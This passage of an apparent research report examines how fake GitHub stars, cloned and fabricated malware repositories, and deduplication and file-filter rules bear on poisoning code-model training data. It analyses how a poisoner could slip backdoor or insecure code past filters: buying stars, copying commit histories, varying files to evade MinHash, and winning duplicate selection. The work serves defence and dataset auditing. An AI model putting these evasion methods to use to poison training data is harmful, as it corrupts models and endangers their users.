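This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were abnormal, but it doesn't measure precision, the share of flagged repositories that really had fake stars, because GitHub also removes malware and pirated software regardless of their stars. The deletion figures do support the postprocessing step, which raised the share deleted among repositories flagged by the low-activity signature from 14% to 79%.

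He et al. call their findings suspected fake stars for this reason. They point out that even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories, it would have wrongly flagged about 180. Publicly accusing 180 legitimate projects would be serious, but a dataset builder would lose almost nothing by leaving them out. The published results can therefore serve as an exclusion list for repositories from before 2025, provided nobody treats a listing as proof of cheating.

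StarScout's cutoff of 50 stars is a more serious problem for builders. He et al. chose it because merchants often sell at least 50 stars at a time, but StarScout only counts a campaign if it has more than 50 suspected fake stars in a month. A repository with exactly 50 purchased stars would meet PolyCoder's threshold but not StarScout's. A repository with 100 purchased stars could also go undetected if they arrived evenly over two months.

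Lower thresholds are more vulnerable to fake stars. A repository could pass daVinci-LLM's ten-star rule with ten purchased stars without StarScout detecting it. Nobody knows how common such small purchases are.

The 10% condition can also miss campaigns for projects that are already popular. If a repository has 1,000 genuine stars and buys 100 more, only about 9% of its stars are fake. StarScout would not report a campaign, yet those 100 stars could change a close ranking or determine which of two near-duplicates is chosen.

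### Whether fake stars attract real ones

People who buy stars for promotion hope that a high count will attract real users. Hao He and colleagues tested this by modeling how the real stars a repository gained each month related to the real and fake stars it had gained earlier. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month and 0.03% the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with larger increases of 0.36% and 0.15%. Having more fake stars from over two months earlier was associated with gaining slightly fewer real ones.

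These are correlations. An inexperienced owner might both buy stars and neglect the project, and the neglect could explain the later decline.

Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 100 of 622 newly listed Python packages at random and adding stars to their repositories. The 75 repositories that received stars only from acquaintances gained a median of about 20, and the 25 that also received purchased stars gained a median of 69. They detected no effect on downloads, forks, reported issues or proposed changes, and the repositories attracted no additional genuine stars. They caution that larger or longer campaigns might be more effective.

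Both studies suggest that fake stars are a poor way to attract programmers. But a repository with no real users can still pass a dataset's star threshold, because fake stars count toward it as much as real ones.

### Tracking fake stars after 2024

Fake stars were still in use in December 2026. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes a campaign with 1,559 GitHub repositories. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that some of the accounts involved had exchanged about 340,000 stars.

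No monthly series comparable to StarScout's appears to exist for 2025 and 2026, and outsiders would now find it difficult to produce one. According to ClickHouse, GH Archive has recorded almost nothing except uploads of commits since the middle of 2025, so it heavily undercounts stars. A researcher who ran StarScout on the newer data might mistake this drop in recorded stars for a drop in fake stars.

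The log has another weakness, which affects older data too. OSS Insight's *FAQ* explains that GitHub's public event feed reports added stars but not removed ones. A builder who counts stars from the log will therefore include fake ones that GitHub has already deleted, so the current count on GitHub is safer.

GitHub has also restricted the information that outsiders need to check stars. In June, GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to list the accounts that had starred it. GitHub said it was making the change because spammers were using these lists to collect user data. But both of StarScout's signatures depend on knowing which account gave each star.

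In September GitHub introduced a partial replacement that provides star counts over time without names (*New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). Tianzhou explains in *The New GitHub Star History API* that it covers every public repository and gives a figure for each day. Tianzhou works on Star History, a charting site that the June restriction had disrupted.

Daily counts are still useful. Swierzy and colleagues recommend looking at how a measure has changed over time, because a convincing history takes more effort to fake than a single total. A builder can now easily see whether a repository gained its stars gradually or nearly all in one week, though a sudden jump can also be genuine.

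*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of open-source frameworks for AI agents, shows why account details matter. It flagged a star as anomalous if at least two of three signs were present: a newly created account, an empty profile, and a burst of at least 50 stars for one repository in an hour. In one framework, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created that same day. In another, AutoGPT, the burst coincided with a popular demonstration, which is an innocent explanation. The study does not claim to have verified any manipulation. An outsider could no longer repeat it in full, since two of the signs require account details and the third requires hourly counts.

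StarScout is still in use. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), which classifies the ways people abuse GitHub, uses it to detect fake stars and introduces its own tests for several other kinds of abuse.

GitHub is in a much better position to act because it has private information about users. It removes fake accounts and stars, but not consistently. He and colleagues found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, and another that still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars after a year. GitHub's Trending page seems harder to manipulate. Only 78 of the repositories with fake-star campaigns (0.42%) appeared there, according to an archive that covers five programming languages.

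He and his colleagues suggest that GitHub could give more weight to stars from active users, or quietly ignore those from suspicious accounts. Either change would make the public count more useful to dataset builders, who cannot make the same adjustment unless they know who gave the stars.

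## Cloned and fabricated repositories on GitHub

Since 2023, security researchers have documented campaigns that put hundreds or thousands of fake projects on GitHub at a time, often with fake stars to promote them. Some of the projects were altered copies of real ones, uploaded so that people would mistake them for the originals, a tactic called repository confusion. Others were made up and had a convincing description but little or no working code.

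The operators wanted people to run malware, usually an infostealer, which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to whoever controls it. Nothing suggests they had training data in mind. But dataset filters use the same stars, forks and long lists of commits that reassure programmers deciding what to download.

### How the campaigns compare

Apiiro's *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024) describes the largest campaign, whose operators copied real Python projects and added malware to them. Terefos's *Stargazers Ghost Network* (2024), a report for the security company Check Point, describes a network of accounts that spread malware for paying customers. Kaspersky's *The GitVenom campaign* (2025), published on Securelist, covers a set of invented projects.

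*I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, a June 2026 post by the programmer who runs the blog Orchid Files, reported about 10,000 copies of small projects. Two more campaigns followed in November. ThreatRoundup's *214 Accounts in 39 Minutes* (2026) summarises reporting on fake Windows applications, and The Hacker News summarises a report by JFrog, a software security company, on fake game cheats.

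In the table, a README is the description that GitHub displays on a project's front page.

| Campaign | Repositories | What made them look real | Where the malware was | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository confusion, 2023–24 | Over 100,000 | Real names and code; thousands of forks each | In the Python code | Hours for most forks; about 1% survived |
| Stargazers Ghost Network, from 2022 | Over 2,200 | Stars, forks and watchers from over 3,000 accounts | Behind a README link, often in a locked archive | Front pages often outlasted the malware they linked to |
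| GitVenom, reported 2025 | Hundreds | Detailed READMEs, tags and automated commits | In source code and build files | Up to two years |
| Copies with original histories, reported June 2026 | About 10,000 | Real code, commits and contributors | In a ZIP archive linked from the README | Many months, sometimes over a year |
| Fake Windows applications, November 2026 | 215, then about 270 | Famous product names and stars | Behind a README link to a fake download page | Four days for nearly all of the first group |
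| Fake game cheats, November 2026 | 1,559, after about 500 earlier ones | About 340,000 exchanged stars | On an outside site | Days for the earlier ones |

GitHub acted fastest against sudden bursts of automated activity. Repositories that looked like ordinary projects lasted much longer, even when there were thousands of them.

### Mass copies of obscure projects

The campaign that Apiiro tracked began in May 2023 with malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The operators forked popular GitHub projects and added commands that installed these packages. After PyPI removed the packages, the operators put the malware directly into GitHub repositories, doing so on a huge scale from November 2023.

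The attackers copied hundreds of projects, many of them bots for social media, and uploaded infected copies under the original names. They then used scripts to fork each copy thousands of times, and promoted the copies on forums and chat servers. Apiiro notes that the originals were obscure, which made it easier for a programmer to pick an infected copy by mistake.

GitHub deleted most of the forks automatically, usually within a few hours. Apiiro estimates that about 1% of the repositories survived, including those the operators had uploaded by hand, and that this still left thousands. The headline figure of 100,000 is therefore only a rough guide to the campaign's size. If 1% was at least 2,000 repositories, the operators must have uploaded at least 200,000, and Apiiro puts the total, including deleted repositories, in the millions.

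Deleting the forks did not always reset the fork count. Apiiro found a repository whose summary still showed thousands of forks although its detailed list of forks was empty. That repository would have met the ten-fork minimum that ByteDance set for Seed-Coder's commit data.

The operators put the malware in the Python code, so a dataset builder would have collected it along with everything else. They hid it under seven layers of encoding, and when run, it first downloaded and ran more code. Some real users also forked the infected copies without noticing, which spread the malware to accounts unconnected to the campaign.

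### Accounts with separate jobs

The group behind the Stargazers Ghost Network took more care to survive deletions. Terefos found that a typical campaign divided the work among four kinds of account:

- A repository account owns the page that victims see, with a download link in the README.
- A commit account edits that link.
- A release account holds the malware, usually in a password-protected archive that scanners cannot open.
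- Stargazer accounts star and fork the page, and add approving reactions to the download.

GitHub usually bans the release account first. The operators then upload the archive from a new account and use the commit account to update the link. In one repository they changed the link six times in two weeks and left the rest of the page unchanged. GitHub usually doesn't ban the repository account or the stargazers, so the page keeps its age and its stars.

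Terefos noticed the network because such dubious pages had so many stars. Many of the accounts that starred them owned an identical filler repository, which contained a licence and a README of a few characters. A search for that pattern found more than 1,100 of these repositories. Other accounts appeared to be stolen, which would give them a genuine history.

The group advertised its service on a criminal forum in July 2023, and Terefos estimated that it had earned about $100,000 from the service by mid-2024. The accounts could have promoted any repository, so a poisoner could hire such a network rather than build one, though there is no evidence that anyone has.

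The repositories would have added little to a code dataset, since many were a single page of template text with the name of one social network swapped for another. From March 2025, Check Point Research tracked more repositories that offered fake modifications for the game Minecraft. Their malware came as .jar files, which hold compiled programs, so a pipeline that collects only source code would have skipped it.

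### Invented projects with malware in the source

GitVenom comes closer to what a poisoner would do. Its operators created fake projects, including an Instagram automation tool, a Telegram bot for managing Bitcoin wallets and a cheating tool for the game Valorant. Each had a well-designed README, possibly written by AI, with instructions for compiling the code. The code did not do what the README described, and Securelist found that most of it performed meaningless actions.

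The operators also faked activity. Kaspersky's *Malicious code on GitHub* reports 200 repositories, each with a timestamp file that a script updated every few minutes, adding a commit each time. At one commit every five minutes, a repository would reach 100 commits, the minimum in Seed-Coder's rule, in under nine hours.

The position of the malware depended on the programming language. In Python projects it came after about 2,000 tab characters on a single line, so a reader had to scroll far to the right to see it. In JavaScript projects it was a function that the main file called. In C, C++ and C# projects it was in a Visual Studio project file, which holds the build settings, and it ran when someone built the program.

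A pipeline that collected these repositories would have picked up the Python and JavaScript malware unless a later filter removed it. It might have taken only the pointless code from the C, C++ and C# projects, because dataset builders often leave out project files. Some of the repositories had been online for two years by the time of the report, long enough for several datasets to have copied them.

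Similar projects have continued to appear. ThaiCERT's *Warning to Developers* (2025) describes Python repositories disguised as investigation tools, cryptocurrency bots and GPT utilities that contained code to install malware. OODA Loop's *Network of 200 GitHub Repositories Used for Malware Infection* reports that the security company Socket found 222 more repositories, spread over 190 accounts. These contained a Go module that was disguised as a network scanner and built around a real open-source tool. The operator has published over 1,200 versions of it since January 2026, 700 of which were malicious.

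### Copies that kept the original history

The programmer behind Orchid Files discovered the 2026 copies by accident. While searching Bing for one of their own projects, the programmer found somebody else's repository with the same name and description. It contained every commit from the original, and GitHub listed the programmer as a contributor. The only difference was a commit from an hour earlier that added a ZIP archive link to the README. The programmer then browsed other projects by tag and found another copied repository with the same kind of link.

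A project's history is easy to copy because the commits are part of the repository. Anyone who clones a public project normally receives all of its commits, with the authors' names and dates, and can upload them to a new account. GitHub matches commits to users by the email addresses in them, so it can list real people as contributors to a project they have never seen. It did not label these copies as forks because the operators had uploaded them as new repositories. GitHub stores stars, issues and pull requests separately, so cloning a project does not copy them.

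Every few hours, someone deleted the latest commit in each copy and uploaded an identical one. The programmer suspected that this helped the copies get past GitHub's security checks. Another developer whose project was cloned writes on freeCodeCamp, a programming tutorial site, that frequent commits also lift a copy to the top of GitHub's search results when users sort them by date.

GitHub removed the two repositories about six weeks after the programmer reported them. The programmer then decided to look for more. GitHub has about 500 million repositories and allows 5,000 automated requests an hour, so checking them all would have taken over eleven years even at one request each. GH Archive still records uploads of commits, so the programmer could use it to find repositories with frequent uploads and examine only those.

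Five days of the log contained 16 million uploads. The programmer first looked for repositories with between two and ten updates every ten hours, which left about 3,000. The programmer then kept only projects that had more than one contributor and in which a person, not a bot, had made the last commit more than a month after the previous one. This left 14 repositories.

While rechecking these 14 before publishing, the programmer saw that all of them had last changed 20 hours earlier. Many copies evidently did not change every few hours, so the filter had rejected them. It had also rejected copies whose latest commit changed nothing. A looser search, for repositories updated between one and 24 times a day, found 40,000, of which about 10,000 fitted the rest of the pattern.

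This count could be too low or too high. The estimate rose from 14 to 10,000 when the programmer relaxed a few assumptions, and the search would still have missed copies that changed less than once a day. The script matched a pattern of commits and links, not malware, so it may also have counted harmless repositories. The programmer states that every archive contained a Trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, but does not describe scanning 10,000 archives.

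Many of the copies had been online for months, and some for over a year. After the programmer published a list of them, GitHub deleted most of the repositories on it. A second run of the script found new ones. The programmer added these to the article but not to the list, and they were still online 14 days later. The programmer concluded that GitHub was deleting reported repositories but not searching for others. A Reddit user had described the scheme in February 2025, 16 months earlier.

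Copying a project's history defeats checks based on commits, contributors or months of activity, because the copy has the original's figures. The fresh commits could even break a tie in the copy's favor under The Stack v2's rules. In this campaign the result would have been nearly harmless, since the operators had changed only the README, but somebody could use the same method with altered source code.

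A star threshold might have kept these copies out, because copies don't inherit the original's stars. Operators who rely on search engines may not need stars. *Github scam investigation* quotes a guide for fraudsters whose author claims that well-chosen topic labels get even repositories without stars into Google's results.

### Stars exchanged among 1,557 accounts

The operators of the fake game cheats generated their own stars. JFrog reported on 1 December 2026 that 1,559 GitHub repositories were advertising cheats, bots and similar tools. The repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts, all registered in mid-November. Another 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and demonstrations, directed people to the repositories.

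*Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, describes at least three waves of malicious repositories. The earliest traces date from 25 November. GitHub deleted a later batch of about 500 repositories along with their accounts. On the night of 29 November, the operators put up a new network in about 11 hours, adding roughly one repository every 30 seconds. Hugging Face has since blocked the pages on its site, but as of 2 December nobody had confirmed that GitHub had removed all the new repositories.

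JFrog traced one of the lures, a supposed tool for the game Roblox, from a Hugging Face page to a GitHub repository, where a file led to an outside site that imitated an official download page. The site displayed a clean antivirus result without a scan report to support it. Its instructions were to paste a command into Windows or open a password-protected archive, which contained an infostealer. The number of victims is unknown.

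To make their new repositories look trustworthy, the accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars. The average is

340,000 ÷ 1,559 ≈ 218 stars per repository.

The next table compares this average with the star counts that dataset builders and researchers have used.

| Selection rule | Stars needed | An average of 218 stars |
|---|---|---|
| daVinci-LLM's own GitHub data | 10 | Passes |
| PolyCoder | 50 | Passes, unless the language has too many other popular projects |
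| The Pile, GitHub part | More than 100 | Passes |
| Seed-Coder, commit data | 100 | Passes on stars, but the rule also requires 100 days of activity |
| SWE-Gym | More than 500 | Fails |
| Top 5,000 Python projects in 2020 | 600 | Fails |

The average does not show how the stars were distributed, so some repositories may have had far fewer. The two failures are also less reassuring than they seem. Each account gave about 218 stars, and so starred only 14% of the repositories in the network. If each had starred 40%, the average would have been over 600. The number of accounts sets the limit, so this network could have given each repository about 1,550 stars.

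At the lowest 2024 merchant price, $0.10 each, 340,000 stars would have cost $34,000. These operators needed only the accounts.

Outsiders noticed other campaigns of this kind because the repositories gained stars so quickly. ThreatRoundup reports that someone registered 214 accounts in 39 minutes on 22 November and used them two days later to publish 215 repositories named after popular Windows applications. None contained any software. They had enough stars to appear in the rankings of a site that tracks fast-rising repositories, where its owner spotted them. GitHub had removed 213 of the repositories within four days. Another 270 accounts had appeared by then, and 267 of their repositories were still online when the site's owner checked.

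InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine repositories, found on 30 November, that posed as installers for AI tools such as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. New accounts had posted them within two hours. It recommends looking for projects with hundreds of stars and no watchers (users who ask GitHub to notify them of changes). A dataset builder could automate that check, but it would not have worked against the Stargazers network, whose accounts also watched the repositories they promoted.

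A week later, Baskin (2026) described another campaign in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*. It is unclear whether the same people ran more than one of these campaigns.

### Removal times and dataset snapshots

A dataset builder copies GitHub at a particular time, so the number of fake repositories in the copy depends on how fast operators upload them and how long they stay online. If operators upload *r* repositories a day and each stays online for *L* days, about *r* × *L* are online at any moment.

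A hypothetical campaign that uploads 500 repositories a day, each removed after four days, has 2,000 online at once. One that uploads only 20 a day but keeps each online for a year has 7,300. Slow campaigns like the copies with original histories may therefore contribute more to a dataset than bursts like those of November 2026, although the bursts attract more attention.

A waiting period widens the difference. If the builder ignores every repository less than *W* days old, the number falls to *r* × (*L* − *W*), or to zero if *L* is smaller than *W*. With a 90-day wait, the fast campaign in the example contributes nothing, while the slow one still contributes 5,500.

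The builder has to measure a repository's age from the day it appeared on GitHub, because the first commit in a copied history may be years older. Even then, a waiting period would not have excluded the GitVenom projects that stayed online for two years.

### What the campaigns imply for training data

The campaigns show that a single operation can create more than a thousand accounts and publish a project from each, and that operators can fake the stars, commits or contributors that several published filters check. Schuster and colleagues could only speculate about this in 2020, but operators can now do it on a large scale.

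The malware was often outside the files that a pipeline collects, so models have not necessarily learned much from these repositories. In the campaign described in Trend Micro's *New BoryptGrab Stealer Targets Windows Users via Deceptive GitHub Pages*, for instance, infections start with ZIP files, and the repositories mainly attract people through search engines. Arctic Wolf dates the earliest accounts in this campaign to April 2025. Clubic's *Près de 300 nouveaux faux dépôts GitHub diffusent des logiciels malveillants* (2026) reports nearly 300 new repositories since late June 2026, each with a link to a fake download page. In another campaign, Trend Micro found the malicious files in GitHub's Releases section, which holds finished downloads separately from the source code.

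A builder would mostly collect READMEs from repositories like these, and perhaps some copied code that is no worse than the original. The Orchid Files campaign alone produced about 10,000 READMEs with a link to an archive, far more than the 250 documents that created a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But those 250 documents all paired the same trigger with the same kind of output, while the READMEs describe different projects and are known to share only the added link. Near-duplicate removal might also filter out many of them.

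The malware in the repositories that Apiiro and Kaspersky studied is a more serious concern because it was in the source code, although attackers wrote it to run on victims' computers, not to influence models. Much of it was encoded, so the training data would have contained long strings of meaningless characters with a short instruction to decode and run them. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on such files makes a model more likely to write harmful code.

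Money is enough to explain these campaigns. A Bitcoin wallet belonging to the GitVenom operators received about 5 bitcoin in November 2024, then worth around $485,000. Poisoning a model offers no such direct income, so the frequency of malware campaigns is a poor guide to how often people would put similar effort into poisoning one. Some people do publish repositories of poisoned code, but nothing connects them to these operators.

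Poisoned code would probably stay online longer than this malware did, because an insecure setting looks like an honest mistake, whereas GitHub can scan for malware and the people harmed by it have reason to complain.

A poisoner with stolen passwords or access keys might not need fake projects. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to add 5,718 commits to 5,561 existing repositories in about six hours. The commits imitated routine maintenance and hid malware in files that automate a project's testing and release. The attacker wanted more credentials, but could have changed the source code instead. Checks for fake stars would not have caught the attack, because the projects were real.

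It is still unknown how much of this material is in existing datasets, but part of it would be easy to measure. Orchid Files' list of 10,000 copied repositories and The Stack v3 are both public, so anyone could check how many of those repositories are in the dataset, though nobody seems to have published a count.

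## What deduplication and rule-based filters remove

A dataset builder who copied GitHub during one of the cloning campaigns would have collected many files thousands of times. Most of those copies would never have reached the training set, because nearly every published pipeline removes duplicates. Pipelines also apply fixed rules to each file, but these usually remove much less. In the 11 languages for which *UltraData-Code* gives detailed counts, the rules removed 9.5% of files, and near-duplicate removal then removed 39.7% of the rest.

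Builders deduplicate mainly because it makes better models. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that models trained on deduplicated text repeated memorised passages ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. *The Stack*, the paper on BigCode's first dataset, found that removing near-duplicates improved code models in every experiment.

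### Exact copies

To find identical files, a program computes a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash and different files almost never do, so the builder can keep one file per hash without comparing whole files. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes this as a first step, using the standard hash function SHA-256, and Huang and colleagues did the same for RefineCode.

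Exact matching was the usual deduplication method for early code models, according to Ben Allal and colleagues. It keeps one file per hash, so it reduces ten thousand identical files to one. But a single extra space changes the hash, so a trivially edited clone counts as a new file. *Code2Doc* (2025) catches some of these clones by deleting comments and collapsing spaces before it compares functions, though it still misses clones whose code has been changed.

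### Jaccard similarity

Near-duplicate removal treats a file as a set of short, overlapping token sequences. It usually compares two sets *A* and *B* by the ratio of shared to total sequences that The Stack v3 uses, which is known as the Jaccard similarity:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) compared files using five-token sequences and treated those with a similarity of at least 0.7 as near-duplicates.

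Suppose that an original file contains 200 different sequences. The table compares it with five other files.

| Other file | Sequences in both | Sequences in either | Similarity | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone that adds 10 sequences | 200 | 210 | 0.95 | Merged |
| Clone that adds 85 | 200 | 285 | 0.70 | Merged |
| Clone that adds 86 | 200 | 286 | 0.699 | Kept |
| Clone with eight scattered one-token changes | 160 | 240 | 0.67 | Kept |
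| Rewritten file with 200 sequences, 60 of them shared | 60 | 340 | 0.18 | Kept |

In the fourth row, scattered edits reduce similarity more than an addition in one place does. Each changed token belongs to five sequences, so eight changes replace 40. Renaming one variable could therefore make a short file look new.

A higher threshold merges fewer files. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) used 0.85. At that threshold, a clone of the same original could add only 35 sequences before it counted as a separate file.

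### How MinHash finds similar files

A billion files make about 500 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare. MinHash avoids this by giving each file a short signature. A hash function turns each of the file's sequences into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest. It repeats this with many hash functions, often 256, and the recorded numbers form the signature.

This works because, if the sequences from two files are pooled, each is equally likely to have the smallest number under any given hash function. The files have the same minimum if that sequence is in both, which happens with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. The share of matching numbers is therefore an unbiased estimate of the similarity, as *Code2Doc* notes. The 0.95 clone should match the original on about 244 of 256 numbers, and the rewritten file should match it on about 45. For two files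 with a true similarity of 0.7, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03, so estimates for pairs near the threshold can fall on either side of it.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long. Builders therefore use locality-sensitive hashing, which cuts each signature into bands and considers two files only if all the numbers in some band match. With *B* bands of *R* numbers each, *PUFFER* (2026) gives the probability that at least one band matches as

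*P* = 1 − (1 − *J*^*R*)^*B*.

The choice of *B* and *R* matters as much as the stated threshold. *UltraData-Code* uses 17 bands of 15 numbers and requires one, two or three matching bands, depending on the file type. RefineCode's description gives 16 bands of 128 numbers. The next table applies the formula to these settings and extends it to the case where three bands must match.

| Settings | *J* = 0.18 | *J* = 0.70 | *J* = 0.85 | *J* = 0.95 |
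|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UltraData-Code*, Go files (one matching band) | Under 0.1% | 8% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| *UltraData-Code*, Python files (three matching bands) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 18% | 99.8% |
| RefineCode as described, 16 bands of 128 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| RefineCode with the numbers reversed, 128 bands of 16 | Under 0.1% | 35% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

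As published, RefineCode's settings would miss the 0.95 clone 97% of the time. The paper may have the numbers of bands and rows swapped, because 128 bands of 16 rows would find half of all pairs at a similarity of about 0.72, close to the usual threshold. An auditor would have to check the released code to learn which settings were used, and so whether lightly edited clones survive.

Some pipelines, including those for Granite and The Stack v3, check the similarity of pairs that match in a band. This removes false matches but can't recover similar pairs that match in no band. Deduplication can also discard more files than intended, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug caused this in The Stack v2. Deduplication cut that dataset from 67.5 TB to 32.1 TB but cut The Stack v3 only from 113.7 TB to 99.3 TB, although other changes to the process may explain part of the difference.

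### What happens to thousands of clones

After finding similar pairs, the program groups them into clusters and normally keeps one file from each. Ten thousand near-identical copies of a poisoned file therefore have a survival rate of one in ten thousand. In the first section's arithmetic, *N* × *s* stays at 1 however many copies the poisoner uploads, far below the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. If the copies closely resemble a real file that the builder has also collected, they don't increase the number of files kept, and at most one of them replaces the real file.

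*UltraData-Code* is an exception. It keeps half of each cluster, rounded up, and describes no separate step for exact copies, so 10,000 clones would leave 5,000 files. Near-duplicate removal took out 45% of the Python files. Since it never removes more than half of a cluster, at least 91% of those files must have had a near-duplicate. Huang and colleagues, who keep one file per cluster, reduced 486 million Python files to 30 million.

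Comparing whole repositories instead of files also lets more clones through. If someone puts the same poisoned file into a thousand otherwise different projects, a repository-level comparison won't match the projects, and every copy survives. Huang and colleagues tried both methods on Python code. Comparing repositories left about three times as many tokens as comparing files, and when they then compared the remaining files individually, 68% of those tokens were still redundant. A model trained on the data deduplicated by file did better on programming problems.

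If file A resembles B and B resembles C, most pipelines put all three in one cluster, even if A and C are quite different. Suppose each file has 200 sequences, B replaces 28 of A's, and C replaces another 28 of B's. A and B have a similarity of 0.75, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.56, and the pipeline can still delete A and keep C. *aiXcoder-7B* avoids this by keeping enough files that every file in the original cluster resembles at least one of them.

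Variety therefore helps a poisoner more than volume, and a language model can supply it easily. When Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the Poison Fountain service, which generates new text or code for each request, 98% were unique. They also examined pages that a public web archive had captured from such tools. The 525 captures from Poison Fountain and another tool that generates fresh text contained 509 distinct documents, while the 179 captures from a third tool, which reused a small pool of pages, contained only 55.

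Deduplication can also miss a passage shared by otherwise dissimilar files. Two files of 200 sequences each that share a 20-sequence poisoned passage have a similarity of just 0.05. Huang and colleagues deduplicated chunks of 4,096 tokens, but this removed almost nothing after file-level deduplication, and such chunks are too long to isolate a short passage. Other tools can find repeated passages within longer documents. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* describes one that found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a web dataset. On code, such a tool would also find many licence notices and standard imports, so the dataset's builder would have to decide which repetitions were suspicious.

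### Which copy the builder keeps

When choosing among duplicates, The Stack v2 and RefineCode both favour the copy with more stars and also consider the latest commit. The Stack v2 uses the commit date only to break ties, while RefineCode's paper does not specify which copy is kept when the one with the most stars is not the latest. Either method would keep a clone over the original if the clone's owner bought enough stars to exceed the original's and made a newer commit.

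The choice of which copy to keep can matter even when the copies are identical. Hugging Face groups The Stack v3's training files by repository so that models can learn how files fit together. If a clone has more stars than the original, deduplication can keep the clone's copy of every file they share. The original's code then appears in training as part of the clone, next to any poisoned files that the clone's owner has added.

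A safer rule would keep the copy from the repository that an independent record shows had the code first. This would stop a clone's owner from displacing the original by buying stars or adding commits. The training data wouldn't have to be outdated, because the builder can take the latest version from that repository. *Code2Doc* keeps the "first occurrence" of an exact duplicate, but that is the first copy its program comes across, which may not be the oldest.

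A builder could try the safer rule on Hugging Face's full version of The Stack v3, which still contains the near-duplicates and includes a cluster number for each file and a creation date for each repository. The creation date alone is not enough, because somebody could upload copied code to an old, empty repository and appear to have had it before the real author. The builder needs to know when the file first appeared, and Hugging Face warns that the file dates in the dataset are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata. The rule would also select the wrong copy if the original was first published on another site or no longer exists.

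### Rules about a file's form

Rule-based filters process one file at a time. The table lists StarCoder2's main rules, from Lozhkov and colleagues, and some of the rules for RefineCode, which Huang and colleagues adjust slightly between languages. Encoded data here means images and other binary data written out as text.

| Dataset | The rule removes a file if | Nuisance it targets |
|---|---|---|
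| StarCoder2 | Its lines average over 100 characters, or one exceeds 1,000 | Data files and generated code |
| StarCoder2 | It has more than 100,000 lines | Data files and generated code |
| StarCoder2 | Letters make up less than 25% of it | Files of numbers and symbols |
| StarCoder2 | A phrase such as "auto-generated" appears in its first five lines | Code written by other programs |
| StarCoder2 | One encoded block exceeds 1,024 characters, or encoded data fills over half the file | Embedded binary data |
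| StarCoder2 | It is a JSON, YAML or similar data file with over 512 lines | Repetitive data |
| RefineCode | It is a Python file that does not parse | Syntax errors |
| RefineCode | Over 40% of its characters are hexadecimal | Data with little program logic |
| RefineCode | Over 30% of its lines are Python imports | Files with little program logic |
| RefineCode | Over 40% of its lines are assertions, which check that a condition is true | Simple, repetitive tests |
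| RefineCode | Over 1% of its lines are placeholders such as "TODO" | Models that write placeholders instead of code |

StarCoder2 exempts formats such as HTML and Markdown from the first rule, but still removes any of these files with a line longer than 100,000 characters. HTML files must also contain at least 100 characters of visible text, making up at least 20% of the file.

In ordinary programming languages, these rules mainly remove a few very large files. The Stack v2 had 56.9 million Python files after deduplication, and StarCoder2's largest model trained on 56.2 million of them. The missing files made up about 1% of the total but 18% of the data by size, and were on average about 16 times as large as the rest. HTML, by contrast, lost 94% of its files.

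The rules can catch malware by accident. The long run of tabs in GitVenom's Python files, for example, would exceed StarCoder2's limit of 1,000 characters per line. The encoded-data rule might also have removed some of the infected files that Apiiro found, depending on how long the encoded blocks were.

But if near-duplicate removal runs before the file rules, the dataset can end up without either the infected copy or the original. Hugging Face confirms that The Stack v2 used this order. Suppose an infected copy has more stars than the original. Deduplication keeps the copy and discards the original, the line-length rule then removes the copy, and neither version reaches the training set. *UltraData-Code* applies its rules first, so a copy that breaks them is removed before it can displace another file. Huang and colleagues recommend applying the rules late because builders adjust them often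 and would otherwise have to repeat the steps that follow. Builders who follow this advice could store the whole cluster of duplicates and use another copy when the first choice fails the rules.

### Why the rules miss bad logic

A file's form reveals almost nothing about whether its code is correct. If someone changes a security setting from "true" to "false", the line gets one character longer, the share of letters barely changes, and the file still parses. Parsing comes closest to testing the code itself, but a program can parse and still do the wrong thing. *UltraData-Code* states that its content checks assess whether text is usable, not whether code compiles or is correct. StarCoder2's rules also check form, which is why they let defective code through at nearly the same rate as real code when Zhang and colleagues tested them.

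Anyone who publishes code can also look up the thresholds. Hugging Face used StarCoder2's rules for The Stack v3 in 2026 with only minor changes, and several of the same limits appear in *UltraData-Code*. A poisoner who writes ordinary-looking files would meet most of these limits without trying.

Tightening the thresholds would not help much, because line length and punctuation don't separate poisoned code from good code. In a hypothetical dataset of 10 million good files and 250 poisoned ones, a stricter rule that removed 5% of the good files and 20% of the poisoned ones would delete 500,000 good files to get rid of 50 poisoned ones. The poisoner could then fix the formatting of the next batch.

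Existing rules already remove some good code. RefineCode's placeholder rule excludes any file shorter than 100 lines that contains even one "TODO". The limit on assertions removes test files, some of which contain the clearest statements of what a program should do. Checking Python code with a Python 3 parser rejects many valid Python 2 programs.

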